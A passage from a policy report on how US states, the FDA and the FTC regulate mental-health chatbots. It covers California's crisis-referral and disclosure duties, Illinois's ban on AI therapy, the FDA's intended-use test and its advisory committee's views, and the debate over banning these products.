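1. **Disclosure.** If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is AI. Users it knows to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break.
2. **A crisis protocol.** The company must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
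3. **Reporting.** From July 2027, it must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made and what its procedures are.

People harmed by a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law could close part of the gap the RAND test found between the makers' own apps and products built through developer access. It exempts a video game character only if the character is limited to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. A studio whose character can talk to a child about suicidal thoughts may therefore need its own crisis protocol.

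The duties are fairly weak. In the tests of whole conversations, chatbots usually noticed danger but often failed to ask about it. The law requires a referral but doesn't require the chatbot to ask any questions. A company could comply with a stock message and a phone number. The referral count will also be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean many users in danger, an oversensitive filter or repeated messages to the same few people.

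The reminders also may not work. In the Stanford experiments, advice influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI. At the FDA meeting described below, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may have to limit what those systems do.

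### Other states and Washington

Utah takes a third approach, with rules specifically for mental-health chatbots. The state allows the chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also limits their makers' ability to sell or share what users tell the chatbots, or to use the conversations for advertising.

More laws may follow. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that Virginia reintroduce legislation, target design features rather than content, and review the effects of any law it passes. Such a review would be especially useful because states are trying very different rules and nobody yet knows which ones protect users.

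The federal government could override some of these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a national framework to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so any override has to come from Congress or the courts. Under the order, the proposed framework should leave state child-safety laws in place. California's protections for minors may therefore be more likely to survive than Illinois's ban, which covers people of all ages.

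In August 2026, Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, set out the options Congress was still considering. They included rules on companion chatbots for minors, prompts to take breaks, limits on the use of personal data, and labels for AI. Greene-Sanders also suggested funding long-term studies, because most of what is known comes from short studies or from the companies.

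### The FDA's test of intended use

A company that satisfies state law may still need the FDA's permission to sell its product. As in Britain, this depends on the product's purpose. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its advisers, explains that software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA can infer that intention from the company's statements and from how it designs and distributes the product.

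Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with any disease is not a device. Some other software does meet the definition but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The examples below combine the briefing paper with sample wellness claims quoted in Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026):

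| Product | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| App that promises relaxation or help with managing stress | General wellness product; not a device if unrelated to disease |
| App that offers people with a diagnosed condition a coping "skill of the day" | Device, but under enforcement discretion |
| Chatbot sold as a treatment for depression | Device that needs FDA review |
| General-purpose chatbot with no medical claims | Usually outside the FDA's oversight |

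A general wellness product must also be low risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a product fails this condition if, without specific regulatory controls, its technology could endanger people. Arguably, any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with distressed people fails it. But the FDA's updated January 2026 guidance mainly added rules for wearable devices, such as watches that estimate blood pressure, and did not specifically address AI products.

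The FDA has shown little interest in regulating general-purpose chatbots. Its then-commissioner, Marty Makary, said of information from services like ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He wanted the agency to promote such products while guarding against major safety concerns. Data & Society is a research institute that studies how people use chatbots. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that everyday use complicates the idea of intended use, since people regularly use language models as mental-health tools. The FDA's power to consider a product's design might allow it to regulate some of these chatbots, because a company that trained its chatbot to conduct therapy exercises would find it harder to claim that this use was unintended.

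### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about chatbots that claim to treat people. The chair ruled out discussion of general-purpose tools at the start. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the committee considered, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The example patient had repeatedly refused to see a therapist but was willing to try software.

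The committee saw benefits in such a product, particularly for people in rural areas and places with few services. Members wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also discussed a one-tap button to connect the patient to emergency help.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the committee's support for trials that use a stronger comparison than a waiting list and exclude as few patients as possible. The committee also wanted makers to report how often a chatbot missed a safety problem and to begin testing under a clinician's supervision. The Therabot trial would meet only part of this standard because, although it was supervised, it used a waiting list and excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

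The FDA then asked about versions of the chatbot with less and less human involvement. The committee would consider sale without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression only if their depression was mild. Members thought it much riskier for a chatbot to diagnose depression itself, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which they said current AI could not do reliably. They thought the riskiest version was one that diagnosed and treated several conditions in people who simply felt sad. According to *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025), members seemed shocked by the agency's questions and were at times lost for words.

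The committee's members were even more cautious about patients aged 21 and under, and wanted large trials in young people, continuous oversight by clinicians and strict limits on use. Yet general-purpose chatbots already do a rough version of what the committee feared most. Without a prescription, a 19-year-old can describe weeks of sadness to one, ask what is wrong and follow suggestions that no trial has tested.

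Speakers at the public hearing disagreed about the boundary between wellness and treatment. Thomas Hull of Slingshot argued that products like Ash could stay in the low-risk wellness category under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the boundary was flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Zuckerman has the stronger argument about categories, since a maker's claims stay the same when a user's condition changes. But her argument does not establish that every wellness chatbot needs a full trial. The audit of Ash suggests that a wellness product can include good crisis detection, and the FDA could require this without treating the product as a cure for depression.

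### Where the FDA stands at the end of 2026

The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions about risk, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA stressed that the paper was neither policy nor draft guidance. According to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation, the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

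When the committee met, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than 20 digital mental-health devices without AI, most of them prescription-only. GAO confirmed in its November 2026 spotlight (GAO-27-109184) that the FDA had not yet authorised any AI chatbot for mental-health care.

Two companies have advertised that their purpose-built chatbots received an FDA designation that can speed up review. GAO explains that the designation covers narrow medical uses and does not guarantee authorisation. The maker still has to show that the product is safe and effective. A patient who reads "FDA designation" in an advert could easily mistake it for approval.

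### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit their effects on children and make money from users' attention.

The commission does not appear to have published any findings yet, and the inquiry has so far given users no new protection. Such inquiries can be slow. The commission's earlier study of social-media and video companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024. The companies' answers could still matter because they may include internal safety tests that outside researchers cannot see. The commission can also use what it learns to open a separate enforcement case.

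### Bans, duties and people with no other help

Of the professional bodies' demands, American lawmakers have done the most to meet those on false credentials. Illinois forbids unlicensed AI therapy, and a second California law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. Utah's privacy rules partly meet the American Psychological Association's call to ban the sale of personal data from AI conversations, and California's crisis protocol partly meets its call for escalation.

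None of these three states requires the independent safety testing that the association wants for systems children can access. The FDA also still leaves a regulatory gap for products sold for one purpose but used for another. Speaking for the association at the FDA meeting, Vaile Wright also asked for a public list of the digital mental-health tools the agency has cleared, so that patients and clinicians could distinguish them from products it has chosen not to regulate. That would be an easy improvement, although the list would currently contain no chatbots.

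The main objection to Illinois's approach is that it takes away help from people who have no alternative. According to the FDA's briefing paper, 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and many of them do not get consistent treatment. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the FDA's committee that digital tools bring the greatest benefit to people receiving no other care. Many of the studies behind that finding compared the tools with waiting lists or other inactive controls, and not all of the tools were chatbots. Still, the finding is some evidence that people without a therapist lose the most if a useful product disappears.

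Supporters of a ban can reply that offering people poor treatment does not give them access to care, and that someone who believes an app is treating their depression may put off looking for a clinician. Members of the FDA's committee also worried that poorer patients would end up with chatbots while others saw human therapists, which could reduce the pressure on governments and insurers to pay for more therapists. These fears are reasonable, though the Mindsurf trial in Mexico found that users became more likely to attend psychotherapy.

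Illinois has left general-purpose chatbots available, so nobody has lost their only source of comfort, but this undermines the case for the ban as a safety measure. If people who can no longer get a purpose-built chatbot turn to ChatGPT instead, they may exchange a product with trained reviewers for one without any of that clinical support. Many former Ash users made this switch after the app's withdrawal.

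The ban on advertising unlicensed AI as therapy is easier to defend than the limits on supervised use, because it protects people from a false impression without preventing them from talking to a chatbot. Stopping a psychologist from trying a tested chatbot with a consenting patient removes one of the safer ways to use the technology and makes it harder to collect evidence. *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots*, from the policy research company Mathematica, suggests that states could instead require independent ethics reviews, pilot tests or randomised trials. Illinois could adopt that approach for licensed clinicians while keeping its ban on apps that pose as therapists. It would still need duties similar to California's to cover the chatbots that most people use.
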